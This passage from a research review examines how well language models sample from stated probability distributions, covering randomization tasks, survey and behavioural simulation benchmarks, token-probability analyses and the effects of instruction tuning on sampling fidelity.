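Gu and colleagues made 1,024 independent calls to each of three Gemini models. The attacker's success rate would have been 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls and B in about 30%, leaving A and D almost uninspected. With 1,024 calls, the expected rate against a perfect sampler is about 77% rather than 75%, because the lowest of four measured shares usually falls a little below a quarter. Chance variation therefore accounts for very little of the result.

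Gu and colleagues report that strong models can identify inspecting each server equally often as the optimal strategy. This is weak evidence that the models know the strategy, because the prompt includes the instruction to select each server with equal probability so that an attacker cannot exploit the agent. The task is better evidence that models can fail to follow an explicit instruction to randomize, even when the prompt includes the reason for it.

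### How well recent models sample

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, measured how a model's answers change with the requested probability. They asked for a "1" with probability *p* and a "0" otherwise, and made 100 independent calls for each value of *p*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a 1 in 45% of cases, it gave a 1 in 2% of them. Its share of ones stayed near 0% for values of *p* below 50% and near 100% for values above. All eight models they tested behaved in roughly this way, and a request for a 1 with probability 49% produced a 0 almost every time.

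When the prompt gave both options a probability of exactly 50%, other preferences determined the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, chose "sun" over "moon" about 98% of the time. Lowering the requested probability of "sun" to 49% reduced its share to 0%. The same happened with all 11 pairs of words that Yang and Zhang tested on this model, so a difference of two percentage points was enough to override even the strongest of these preferences.

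The rule that models return the most probable outcome works well for two outcomes but less well for three. In one test, Yang and Zhang set the probability of "1" to 40% and that of "2" to 10%, which left 50% for "0". The share of zeros ranged from 0% to 100% across five models, so some models were avoiding the most probable outcome. Yang and Zhang suggest that these models may be biased against the token "0" or the option listed last.

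Zhao and colleagues ran a broader test of 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 standard probability distributions. For each distribution, they collected 1,000 draws from separate calls and, in another condition, asked for 1,000 draws in a single reply. A model passed on a distribution if a statistical test found no significant difference between its draws and the target at the 0.01 level. With separate calls, one model passed on one distribution and the other ten passed on none. With a single reply, the median model passed on one distribution (7%) and the best model passed on six (40%).

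One of the 15 targets gives a 1 with probability 0.7 and a 0 otherwise, so it is equivalent to the 70/30 target in Jang and colleagues' experiment. For a target with the outcomes 0 and 1, Zhao and colleagues' error measure equals the TV. With separate calls, this error was between 0.27 and 0.32 for eight of the 11 models, close to the 0.30 expected from total collapse, where a model always answers 1. The other three models scored 0.18, 0.12 and 0.02.

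Zhao and colleagues also gave six of the models practical tasks with explicit targets. In one, they asked each model to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions in separate calls and told it to spread the correct answers evenly over A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 54.6% of questions and at A in 4.5%. GPT-4o put it at B in 46.8% and at D in 5.5%. Gu and colleagues saw a similar preference for C in Gemini models, but their prompt did not mention the answer's position.

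In the other task, the models wrote descriptions of people for an image generator, and the prompt gave target shares for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour. GPT-4o described men in 75.0% of its outputs, against a target of 49.5%, while Llama 4 Scout described women in 97.2%, against a target of 50.5%. GPT-4o described Asian people in 33.5% of its outputs and Hispanic people in none, though the targets were 6.5% and 20.0%. Llama 3.3 70B made 96% of the coats green when the prompt asked for seven colours equally often. These errors are hard to explain as a preference for the most probable outcome. Other associations seem to influence a model's choice when it is part of a longer text.

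*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of targets, with 448 problems. These include named distributions, short programs, lists to shuffle and descriptions of everyday random processes. For each problem, the paper compares 100 draws from independent calls with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. The main test was run with reasoning switched off.

The main score, KS@100, is the share of problems a model passes under a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of draws at or below each value. A model fails a problem only if the p-value is under 0.0001, which with these numbers of draws requires a gap of more than about 0.22. A model can therefore pass with fairly large errors.

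| Sampler | KS@100 |
|---|---|
| Python random number generator | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 32.64% |
| GPT-4o | 23.90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 17.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.70% |

No model passed more than a third of the problems in this test. Neither size nor recency predicted success well. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, scored higher than GPT-5.4. GPT-4o also scored higher than GPT-5.4, the reverse of their order in Jang and colleagues' experiments. The two studies used different targets, and a model may do better on one kind of target than on another. Many of the targets in UnpredictaBench have a wide range of numerical outcomes.

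Small samples would have hidden most of these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 97.76% of the problems when Abaskohi and colleagues used two draws per problem, 33.82% with 20 draws, and 4.70% with 100.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The results show no sign of steady improvement from one generation to the next, but later models may not fail in the same way.

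### Whether repeating the target counts as knowledge

When a prompt contains "A: 70%, B: 30%" and GPT-4o writes the same text back, it may only be copying. A few lines of code could do that without representing a probability. If GPT-4o is only copying, the experiments of Meister and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues compare an easy copying task with a difficult sampling task, and it is misleading to say that the model "knows" the distribution.

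This is a good objection to the word "knows", but it doesn't explain the bad draws. The model had the same numbers in its prompt when it sampled as when it described the target, and the swap test shows that those numbers affected its answer.

Copying can be distinguished from two more demanding abilities. A model recognizes a distribution if it can judge whether given data fit it. It supplies a distribution if it can produce probabilities that the prompt does not contain, either by working them out or from what it learned in training. The studies test these abilities to different degrees:

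| Source | What the prompt gives | Ability tested besides sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Meister and colleagues, coin test | probability of heads | copying; writing a list in the right proportions |
| Jang and colleagues, stated targets | all the probabilities | copying; writing a list in the right proportions |
| Xiao and colleagues | a probability and 100 flips | recognizing |
| Gu and colleagues, server task | an instruction to choose equally often | at most copying |
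| Yang and Zhang, gene task | two counts | supplying, by calculation |
| Zhao and colleagues | a named distribution or target shares | none |
| Abaskohi and colleagues | a named distribution, a program or a scenario | none |

Writing a list of outcomes requires slightly more than copying the probabilities. To write 20 outcomes for the target 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, a model has to convert the probabilities into counts of 10, 4, 2, 2 and 2 and keep to them. The recognition task requires still more, because the model has to estimate the proportion of ones in 100 flips and allow for chance variation, but the question still includes the probability it has to judge.

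The gene task is the most direct answer to the copying objection. Yang and Zhang described a fragment of genetic material, called a read, that matches two genes equally well. So far, 1,000 other reads have matched only gene A and 1,500 have matched only gene B. They asked the model to assign the new read to one gene and told it that the final results should mirror the genes' true activity as closely as possible. To keep the proportions right over many such reads, the model should choose A with probability 1,000/2,500, or 40%.

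The prompt does not include the correct probability of A, which is 40%. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested calculated it correctly in all 100 runs. They then answered A in almost none of those runs. When the researchers changed the counts so that the correct probability of A rose above 50%, the models answered A almost every time.

The prompt asks for accurate overall proportions, not the best guess for each read, which would be B. The models calculated in their reasoning that they should choose A 40% of the time, but their answers departed from that target. Copying cannot explain this departure, because the models had worked out the target themselves. The calculation is simple, so the task shows only that the gap remains when a model has to do a little arithmetic to find the target.

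Results are less clear when the target is harder to find. Yang and Zhang gave five models a version of Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails and one of them, the matcher, wins if the choices agree. The matcher wins or loses $1.50 when it picks heads and $1.00 when it picks tails. If it picks heads 40% of the time, its average payoff is zero whatever the opponent does:

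$$0.4 \times 1.50 - 0.6 \times 1.00 = 0$$

The models could work out the right strategy in their reasoning, but none followed it. As the payoffs changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 jumped from one answer to the other, as they had in the simpler tests. The answers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 changed irregularly.

When Yang and Zhang presented a similar game as a business decision about whether a start-up should sell a luxury or an affordable product, the models were much less likely to look for a mixed strategy. Instead, they tried to guess what the competitor would do, and their choices were hard to predict. If a model samples poorly in this game, it may not have worked out the target probabilities, so the poor sampling is not clear evidence of a gap between knowing a distribution and sampling from it.

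The same ambiguity affects many of the problems in *Bad Dice Players* and *UnpredictaBench*. One UnpredictaBench problem describes six components that fail independently with probabilities between 3% and 6%, and asks for one possible number of failures. The model has to work out that the answer should be zero about 76% of the time. If it samples badly, it may have the wrong distribution or be unable to sample from the right one. Zhao et al. and Abaskohi et al. did not ask the models to state the distributions, so their results measure sampling fidelity and cannot establish a describe–sample gap.

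Even where a gap is clear, stating a distribution may be easier than sampling from it for a reason unrelated to knowledge. Stating probabilities is an ordinary task with one right reply, while sampling requires the model to divide its probability among several replies. Jang and colleagues accept that stating the distribution is easier for current models. They argue that people who use models to simulate a population usually rely on sampling and could get more accurate results by asking for the distribution.

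None of these experiments tests whether a model can both recall a distribution and sample from it. Testing both requires a target that the prompt doesn't give but researchers can measure independently, such as the answers people gave to a survey question.

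## Comparisons with human survey and behavioural data

In an opinion survey, the target distribution is the share of a group that chose each answer. If a prompt gives the question and names the group but leaves out the results, the model has to supply the target from what it learned in training. Silicon sampling is the use of models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) divides it into emulation, which pools many individual answers from a model, and estimation, which prompts the model for the whole distribution.

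### The survey benchmark

Several later studies build on a benchmark that Meister and colleagues released in 2024 and published in April 2025. It has three datasets:

- OpinionQA has 100 questions from surveys of Americans by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. The target groups are Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people.
- GlobalOpinionQA has 100 questions from two international surveys, chosen because countries disagree on them. For example, 67% of respondents in Japan and 1% in Pakistan said that drinking alcohol was morally acceptable.
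- NYT Book Opinions covers 235 books from a New York Times list. The researchers recruited 346 people, who read summaries of 26 books each and rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read them. The groups are Democrats, Republicans, men and women.

Meister and colleagues tested the model without steering and with two kinds of prompt that steer it towards a group. In persona steering, the prompt instructs the model to simulate an answer from a group, such as Democrats. Few-shot steering adds the group's actual answer shares on five similar questions. To discourage copying, they took the ten most similar questions and kept the five whose answer shares differed most.

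They then obtain the model's distribution from its token probabilities for the answer letters, from a list of 30 answers in one reply, or from percentages it states. The score is the total variation distance (TV) between this distribution and that of the group's real answers, averaged over questions, groups, datasets and the two kinds of steering.

| Model | Stated distribution | List of 30 | Token probabilities | Gap between list and stated |
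|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available | 44% |

A uniform guess, which gives every answer the same probability, scores 0.363. All the stated distributions and lists did better than this. The token probabilities did worse for all three models that provided them, and were concentrated on one or two answers.

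The last column is the knowledge-to-simulation gap, or simulation penalty, which for GPT-4 is 0.278/0.229 − 1, or 21%. The gap compares two abilities and doesn't measure how good either is. GPT-3.5 has the smallest gap because its stated distributions are the worst in the table. Its lists are also worse than GPT-4's. Opus has the largest gap partly because it states distributions best.

There were also exceptions to the averages. When the prompt named no group, Haiku's lists were closer to the groups' answers than its stated distributions were (0.372 against 0.427 on OpinionQA, and 0.226 against 0.265 on the books). These cases are weak evidence about sampling, since the model wasn't told which group to match. But with persona steering, GPT-3.5's lists were also slightly closer than its stated distributions on the books (0.226 against 0.239).

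Meister and colleagues tried to correct the token probabilities by rescaling them with a temperature. GPT-4's score improved from 0.550 to 0.273, about the same as the score for its lists, which means much of the original error came from probabilities that were too extreme. They chose the temperature using the human answers, which a researcher simulating a new survey wouldn't have. Llama's score hardly changed, at 0.469, but this can't be the best available result, because a very high temperature would have made the probabilities uniform and brought the score close to 0.363.

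Liu and colleagues object to ranking the read-outs by distance alone. When a model's stated distribution and token probabilities disagree, such a ranking can favour a distribution that nobody would observe by sampling. This matters much more to a researcher studying what opinions a model expresses to its users than to one who only wants to estimate what people think.

### Sampling noise in the lists

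Chance error puts a list of 30 answers at a disadvantage to a set of percentages. Even 30 random draws from a group's true distribution would differ from it, by an average of 0.115 according to Meister and colleagues. A perfect sampler would therefore score 0.115 on average and a perfect describer 0, and the formula would give an infinite gap between them.

Subtracting 0.115 from each list's score would overcorrect, because some chance deviations move a list closer to the target instead of adding to its error. With the subtraction, GPT-4's lists would score 0.163, well below the score for its stated distributions.

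A fairer test would give both methods the same noise:

1. Ask the model for a stated distribution.
2. Draw 30 answers from it with an ordinary random number generator.
3. Compute the TV between those 30 answers and the human distribution, then repeat the draw many times and average.
4. Compare this average with the score of the model's own lists.

Meister and colleagues do not report this test, but a rough calculation shows how much sampling noise could raise the TV. Suppose a group's answers are evenly spread over four options and the model's stated distribution has a TV of 0.23. If the model states 36.5%, 36.5%, 13.5% and 13.5%, drawing 30 answers raises the average TV only to about 0.24. If it states 48%, 25%, 25% and 2%, the average rises to about 0.29. GPT-4's lists scored 0.278, so noise could account for a small part of its gap or for all of it. Noise is less likely to explain all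 of the larger gaps for Llama and Opus.

This calculation assumes that the items in a list behave like random draws, but there is evidence that they don't. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a target in the prompt, its lists were in nearly the same order every time and matched the target more closely than random draws usually would. In Meister and colleagues' coin test, GPT-4's probability of writing heads changed with the position in the list. A model that plans its list can match a four-option distribution with a rounding error of about 0.02.

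If models plan their survey lists in the same way, sampling noise explains little of the penalty. The penalty would then mostly measure how much accuracy a model loses when it turns percentages into a string of 30 letters, which is a different problem from failing to draw at random. The difference between GPT-4's token probabilities and its stated distributions doesn't depend on whether models plan their lists, because token probabilities contain no sampling noise.

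### How accurate the stated distributions are

A model can have a large describe–sample gap and still describe people badly. GPT-4's score of 0.229 means that its stated distribution misplaces almost a quarter of the probability on average.

Meister and colleagues asked online workers to estimate the answer shares in the two American datasets, collecting four estimates per question. The workers' average error was 0.250. On the same questions, GPT-4's error was 0.204 with stated distributions and 0.237 with lists, while GPT-3.5's was 0.259 with stated distributions. Meister and colleagues consider the workers' accuracy a weak standard, since people are known to misjudge what supporters of the other party think. They add that nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people's opinions.

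The questions about books were harder for the models than the political questions. A uniform guess scored 0.223 on them, and no model beat that score by any method with persona steering alone. Models answering as Democrats overstated Democrats' interest in reading the books. They answered "very likely" to read a book 25% of the time and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, while the real figures were 12% and 33%. Few-shot steering greatly reduced this error.

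Part of the difficulty is that each book had only about 18 human ratings from each group. If 30 random draws differ from the underlying distribution by 0.115, then 18 differ by about 0.15, so even a perfect estimate of the wider group's distribution would differ from the ratings by roughly that much.

Accuracy also depends on whose opinions the model is describing. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared stated distributions with answers from 66 countries and regions to 144 questions in the World Values Survey. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average of the models tested, at 0.862. Liu and colleagues used stated distributions because of Meister and colleagues' results, and did not test sampling.

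### One simulated respondent per call

Silicon sampling usually collects answers through separate calls, not as a list. The researcher writes a short description of a person, asks the model to answer as that person, and pools the answers from many personas. Jang and colleagues tested this procedure with GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA items, all with five-point answer scales. They wrote 100 personas, each with a combination of race, sex, age, education, income and party found among real Pew respondents. Every persona answered every item once, which took 10,000 calls.

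The pooled answers had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.46 from the Pew results. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the population's distribution, with no personas and one call per item, the TV was 0.22. Sampling noise can't explain the difference, because even if opinion were evenly split over the five options, 100 answers drawn at random from that distribution would have an average TV from it of only about 0.08.

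Three smaller open models gave similar results. Their pooled persona answers scored 0.436 to 0.525 and their stated distributions scored 0.240 to 0.293, though one model returned a usable distribution for only 82 of the 100 items. On 24 other Pew items with two to four options, the stated distributions again scored better for all three models, by 0.07 to 0.16.

Jang and colleagues measured how much each persona's answers varied by running 100 persona-item pairs 50 times each. GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs, and it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls for 80 of them.

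This is not necessarily a mistake. A real person asked the same question 50 times might well give the same answer, and the pooled result can be right even if no persona ever varies. With *M* personas, the pooled probability of answer *x* is the average of the personas' own probabilities:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(x \mid \text{persona } m)$$

The average could match the survey even if each term were 0 or 1, provided the right share of personas gave each answer.

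Six attributes are not enough to make this likely, because thousands of people share them and still disagree with one another. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 60% of one and 55% of the other agree with a statement, so that overall agreement is 57.5%. A model that always gives each group's majority answer will produce an estimate of 100%, which is 42.5 percentage points too high. If agreement in the second group were 45%, the model's estimate would be 50%, close to the true figure of 52.5%. Its accuracy depends on whether the groups happen to have different majorities.

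The 57% figure therefore shows how rigid the personas were, and the TV of 0.46 shows that this rigidity did not average out. The personas still had some effect on the answers. Of 50 items with enough respondents from both parties, Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning personas gave significantly different answers on 27, and all the personas gave the same answer on only 6.

Jang and colleagues used the same 100 personas for every item, although different people had answered different surveys. To test whether this mismatch caused the error, they sampled 100 actual respondents to each item, using the survey's weights, and described them with the same six attributes. The TV was 0.484, slightly worse than 0.459 for the original personas, but the difference was not statistically significant. A poor demographic match to the survey's respondents therefore does not explain the error.

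Even with the control, the two methods differed in more than the form of the answer, because the pooled answers came from prompts with personas and the stated distributions came from prompts without them. Personas may lead a model to exaggerate group differences, as they did with Democrats and books. Jang and colleagues suggest that closer matching may have slightly increased stereotyping.

To separate the two effects, researchers must keep the personas the same and change only what they ask each one for. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes such a design. Each persona either states a distribution or picks a single option, and the researchers average the distributions or count the choices. The OpinionQA experiment lacks this control, so although it is a good practical guide to estimating public opinion, it doesn't measure how much of the error comes from sampling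 alone.

### Whether ignorance explains the sampling error

Jang and colleagues tested item by item whether stating a distribution is more accurate only on questions whose answers the model happens to know, with sampling the safer method elsewhere. Across the 100 items, the error of the stated distribution and the error of the pooled personas were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.008.

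If the pooled answers were random draws from the distribution GPT-4o states, items with inaccurate stated distributions would also tend to have inaccurate samples. There is no such relationship, which suggests that something else determines the sampling error. It may depend on how popular the personas' most common answer is among real respondents, which has little to do with how well the model can describe the full range of opinion.

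On the 25 items where GPT-4o's stated distributions were least accurate, they had an average TV of 0.339, compared with 0.494 for the pooled personas. Stating was still more accurate, even though choosing the items this way biases the comparison against it. These results all come from American surveys, however, and a model might know too little about some other population for either method to be useful.

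### Games and personality tests

*BehaviorBench* extends the comparison to newer models and to behaviour as well as opinions. Its human data come from economic games played online and a 50-item personality questionnaire. For nine tasks, the researchers compared the human distribution with a model's pooled individual answers and with a distribution the model stated in a single reply.

They measured error with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move along a scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 100, moving 10% of the answers from 40 to 50 gives a distance of 1 point. Unlike TV, this measure therefore gives misplaced probability more weight the farther it has to move. The scores can't be compared with TV scores or between tasks that use different scales.

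| Model | First move in a game, pooled | First move in a game, stated | Questionnaire from demographics, pooled | Questionnaire from demographics, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.36 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.54 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.85 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2 | 10.45 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.31 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

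Resampling the human players gives an error of about 2.0 for the games, so noise in the human data explains little of the difference between the error for pooled moves (20 or more) and the error for the general-purpose models' stated distributions (5 to 11).

Scores for individual games suggest that some models made the same move every time. In Push/Pull, a two-choice game based on the prisoner's dilemma, three Claude models scored 57.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.0. If people split 57 to 43, a model that always chose the less popular move would score exactly 57.0, and one that always chose the more popular move would score exactly 43.0. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much money to share, all nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored exactly 25.8, which is unlikely unless they all kept giving the same answer.

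The game prompts contain no personas, so they avoid the main weakness of the OpinionQA experiment. But they ask the model for a move, and a model might interpret this as a request to play well instead of imitating a random player, in which case always making the same move could be sensible.

The questionnaire tasks help explain when personas work, because they differ in how much information the model is given about each real person before it predicts one of that person's answers. The table averages results across the 13 general-purpose models that *BehaviorBench* tested in both ways.

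| What the prompt gives about each person | Pooled answers | Stated distribution | Models for which stating was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.86 | 0.42 | 13 of 13 |
| Answers to earlier items | 0.50 | 0.42 | 13 of 13 |
| Answers to all 49 other items | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1 of 13 |

When the prompts described people only by their demographics, the pooled answers had about twice the error of the stated distributions. When the prompts included 49 other answers from each person, the pooled answers had the lower error for every model except Qwen3-4B, the smallest. The variety in the prompts probably replaces the variety missing from the model's draws. A model that gives one best guess per person will still produce a realistic spread of answers if the people in its prompts differ in enough relevant ways, but six demographic attributes leave out most of those differences.

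A model given detailed personas may predict individuals well enough for their answers to add up to roughly the right distribution. Good results from such personas therefore don't show that the model can sample.

### Models that sample better than they describe

Centaur-70B reverses the usual pattern. Its developers trained it on data from psychology experiments to reproduce participants' choices. In all nine tasks, its pooled answers were closer to the human distribution than its stated distributions were. Its stated distributions ranked last among the models tested both ways, while its pooled answers ranked second among all 20 models in the benchmark.

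*BehaviorBench* reports a similar tendency in other models trained on human behaviour, but the evidence is weaker. One version of Socrates, which was trained on social science surveys, did better with pooled answers on three of the nine tasks, and another version did better on five. OSim-8B, trained on conversations and role-play, also did better on five.

Centaur's answers were also about as varied as people's. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, averaged 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the leading general-purpose models. So a language model can produce a realistic spread of answers even when it generates one answer per call. A training experiment in *BehaviorBench* supports this. Training Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 649,000 examples, mostly of human behaviour, improved their pooled distributions by 46% to 63%.

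Varied answers make a model less accurate at predicting a particular person, just as spreading guesses lowered accuracy in the card-guessing test. Given only demographics, Centaur predicted 24.7% of questionnaire answers correctly, against 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it ranked 18th of the 20 models at predicting individuals. However, the extra training also improved predictions of individuals by 4% to 12%, so producing varied answers and predicting individuals are not completely opposed goals.

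Centaur's draws contain information about human behaviour that is missing from the distributions it writes. Its stated distribution for the games had a larger error than Qwen3-4B's (32.31 against 12.24), but its pooled moves had a smaller one (16.9 against 26.9). This reversal also weakens the idea that a stated distribution measures a model's knowledge, while its draws measure only how well it can act on that knowledge.

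Centaur's descriptions may instead be poor simply because its training damaged its ability to follow unfamiliar instructions. It answered only 37.7% of the benchmark's economics questions correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model of the same size, answered 65.8%. Even if so, its draws would still be better evidence than its descriptions of what it had learned about people, because the failure would be in writing the distribution down.

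## Evidence from token probabilities and stages of training

The frequencies of a model's answers can show that it samples badly, but not why. Token probabilities show whether the error is present before the decoder picks a token. Comparing a model with its earlier versions shows when in training the error grew.

### Two different computations

When a model states a distribution of 70% A and 30% B, it writes the figures as text, so it should put nearly all its probability on the token "70" where that number belongs. To sample from the same distribution, it must give the token "A" itself a probability of 70%. The logit of A must then exceed the logit of B by about 0.85 nats, and both must be well above the logits of all other tokens.

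A model can state the correct number across a wide range of token probabilities. If the log-probability of "70" exceeds that of all other tokens combined by 5 nats, the model writes "70" 99.3% of the time, and a lead of 15 nats works just as well. Sampling leaves little room for error in the difference between the log-probabilities of A and its alternative. A 70% chance of A requires a difference of 0.85 nats, and an error of 1 nat changes that chance to 86% or 46%. The required difference also varies with the target, from 0 for a 50% chance of A to 2.2 nats for 90%.

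Ordinary training does not force the internal representation that produces the text "70" to also set the logit difference between A and B. Next-token prediction could teach this link if the training text often stated odds and then reported single outcomes at those odds, but such passages are probably rare.

Networks can learn frequencies that appear directly in their training text. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on numbers drawn from known distributions and written out in English words. The models learned many of these distributions but failed when the probabilities depended on properties of the numbers that word patterns did not reveal. The right frequencies for a 70/30 draw also depend on what the numbers in the request mean, although Ranga and colleagues did not test such requests.

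A list of samples written in one reply can have the right proportions even if the token probabilities are wrong at every step. Jia Gu, Liang Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, gave eight models a target distribution, asked for a long list of numbers, and recorded the token probabilities at each position. One target gave the number 4 a probability of 20% and eight other numbers 10% each. Four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, put nearly all the probability on one number at each step. Their average error, converted to total variation distance (TV), was about 0.78 at each step but 0.11 for the finished lists. The other four, including GPT-4o, averaged 0.43 at each step and 0.14 for the lists.

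Jia Gu and colleagues found almost no sign that the models achieve this by raising the probability of numbers that are underrepresented so far. The correlation between a number's shortfall and the next change in its probability was below 0.1. The researchers suggest that the models with concentrated probabilities follow an overall plan for the list, but they did not test this directly.

### Logit gaps and the temperature they would need

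Jang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's logits for four of their targets. The next table compares the measured gap between the two most probable answers with the gap that each target requires. Dividing the measured gap by the required gap gives the temperature that would correct the odds, assuming that these two answers also have the highest target probabilities. The provider's maximum temperature is 2.

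| Target | Measured gap (nats) | Required gap (nats) | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 14.75 | 0.85 | about 17 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 3.75 | 0.51 | about 7 |
| 0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0.50 | 9.21 | 0 | none is high enough |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | over 16 | 0.29 | over 56 |

No single temperature would correct all four targets. No temperature would work for the target split evenly between 1 and 5, because dividing 9.21 by a finite number never gives 0.

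Stating the target distribution in the prompt made GPT-4o's token probabilities more concentrated. Without the target, the log-probability of A was 6.50 nats higher than that of B. An instruction to answer A 70% of the time should have reduced this gap to 0.85 nats, but increased it to 14.75. For the target with five unequal options, the two most probable answers were tied without the instruction and more than 16 nats apart with it. The instruction therefore changed the logits substantially, but mainly in favour of one answer.

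### Base models and their tuned versions

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two models with their base versions. They asked each for a random digit from 0 to 9 and read the probabilities for the first token, with written reasoning switched off.

OLMo3-7B-Think put 69.4% of its probability on the digit 3, while its base version put 13.2% on 3 and at most 13.6% on any digit. Qwen3-8B put about 66% on one digit and 31% on another, while its base version put between 5% and 14% on each digit. The total variation distance from a uniform distribution was 0.65 for OLMo3-7B-Think and 0.77 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.11 and 0.12 for their base versions. The tuned models normally reason before answering, so their first-token probabilities may not match the choices they make in ordinary use.

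An even target also favours any model that spreads its answers, whether or not it has followed the request, so uneven targets are a better test. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three uneven targets and two even ones (a fair coin and a choice from 1 to 5). The last two rows of this table are calculated reference points for 200 draws.

| Sampler | Mean TV over five targets | TV on the 70/30 target |
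|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, base | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, tuned | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Even choice that ignores the target | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Always the most probable answer | 0.54 | 0.30 |

In all three families, the tuned model had a higher average error than its base model, and this was also true in a second run with a different random seed. On every target, tuned Qwen's total variation distance matched that of a model that always gives the same answer.

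The base models were not good samplers either. Their average error was about the same as that from choosing evenly and ignoring the stated probabilities. On the target 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, an even choice has a TV of 0.30, and the three base models scored between 0.30 and 0.36. Much of their advantage over the tuned models therefore seems to come from spreading their answers rather than following the target. The base models, especially Mistral, did better than an even choice on the 70/30 target, but this could reflect either the stated probabilities or an existing preference for A.

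The one clear exception to the effect of tuning was Llama on the 70/30 target. The tuned model had a TV of 0.02, as close as a perfect sampler would usually come in 200 draws, while its base scored 0.15. Instruction tuning therefore does not make every target impossible to sample. A general habit of choosing one of two options 70% of the time can't explain the result, because the same tuned model had a TV of 0.41 on the fair-coin target. Swapping the two probabilities, as Jang and colleagues did for GPT-4o, would help show whether Llama was following the numbers.

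Tuning slightly improved the proportions in Llama's lists while making its separate draws worse. The lists had an average TV over the five targets of about 0.08 for the base model and about 0.06 for the tuned model, so the base model could already produce roughly the right proportions in a list.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) extended the comparison to models with 70 billion parameters. They tested Llama 3.1 in its base version and four tuned versions, three of them from a training recipe called Tulu. Each model repeatedly picked a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were spread much more evenly than those of any tuned model, although 7 was already their most common answer. The 70-billion-parameter models' answers were less even than those of the 8-billion-parameter models,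 both before and after tuning.

West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could read their token probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program countered the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The scores below are the percentage of rounds the model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
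|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Full Tulu recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's own tuning | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Even random choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

The base model scored best in every column. The prompts described the games but did not ask the models to choose at random, so a tuned model may have been trying to outguess its opponent. The games are therefore better evidence of predictable behaviour than of a failure to sample from a known target.

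### Changes over the course of training

Base and tuned models differ in many ways, so Jang and colleagues looked for the step that increased the error. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, and measured the average TV over the same five targets:

- The base model had a TV of 0.236.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, raised it to 0.321.
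- Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs, raised it to 0.411.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, raised it to 0.442.

Each stage started from the result of the previous one, so the differences do not measure the separate effect of each method. For example, the last stage added only 0.031 but might have added more if it had come first.

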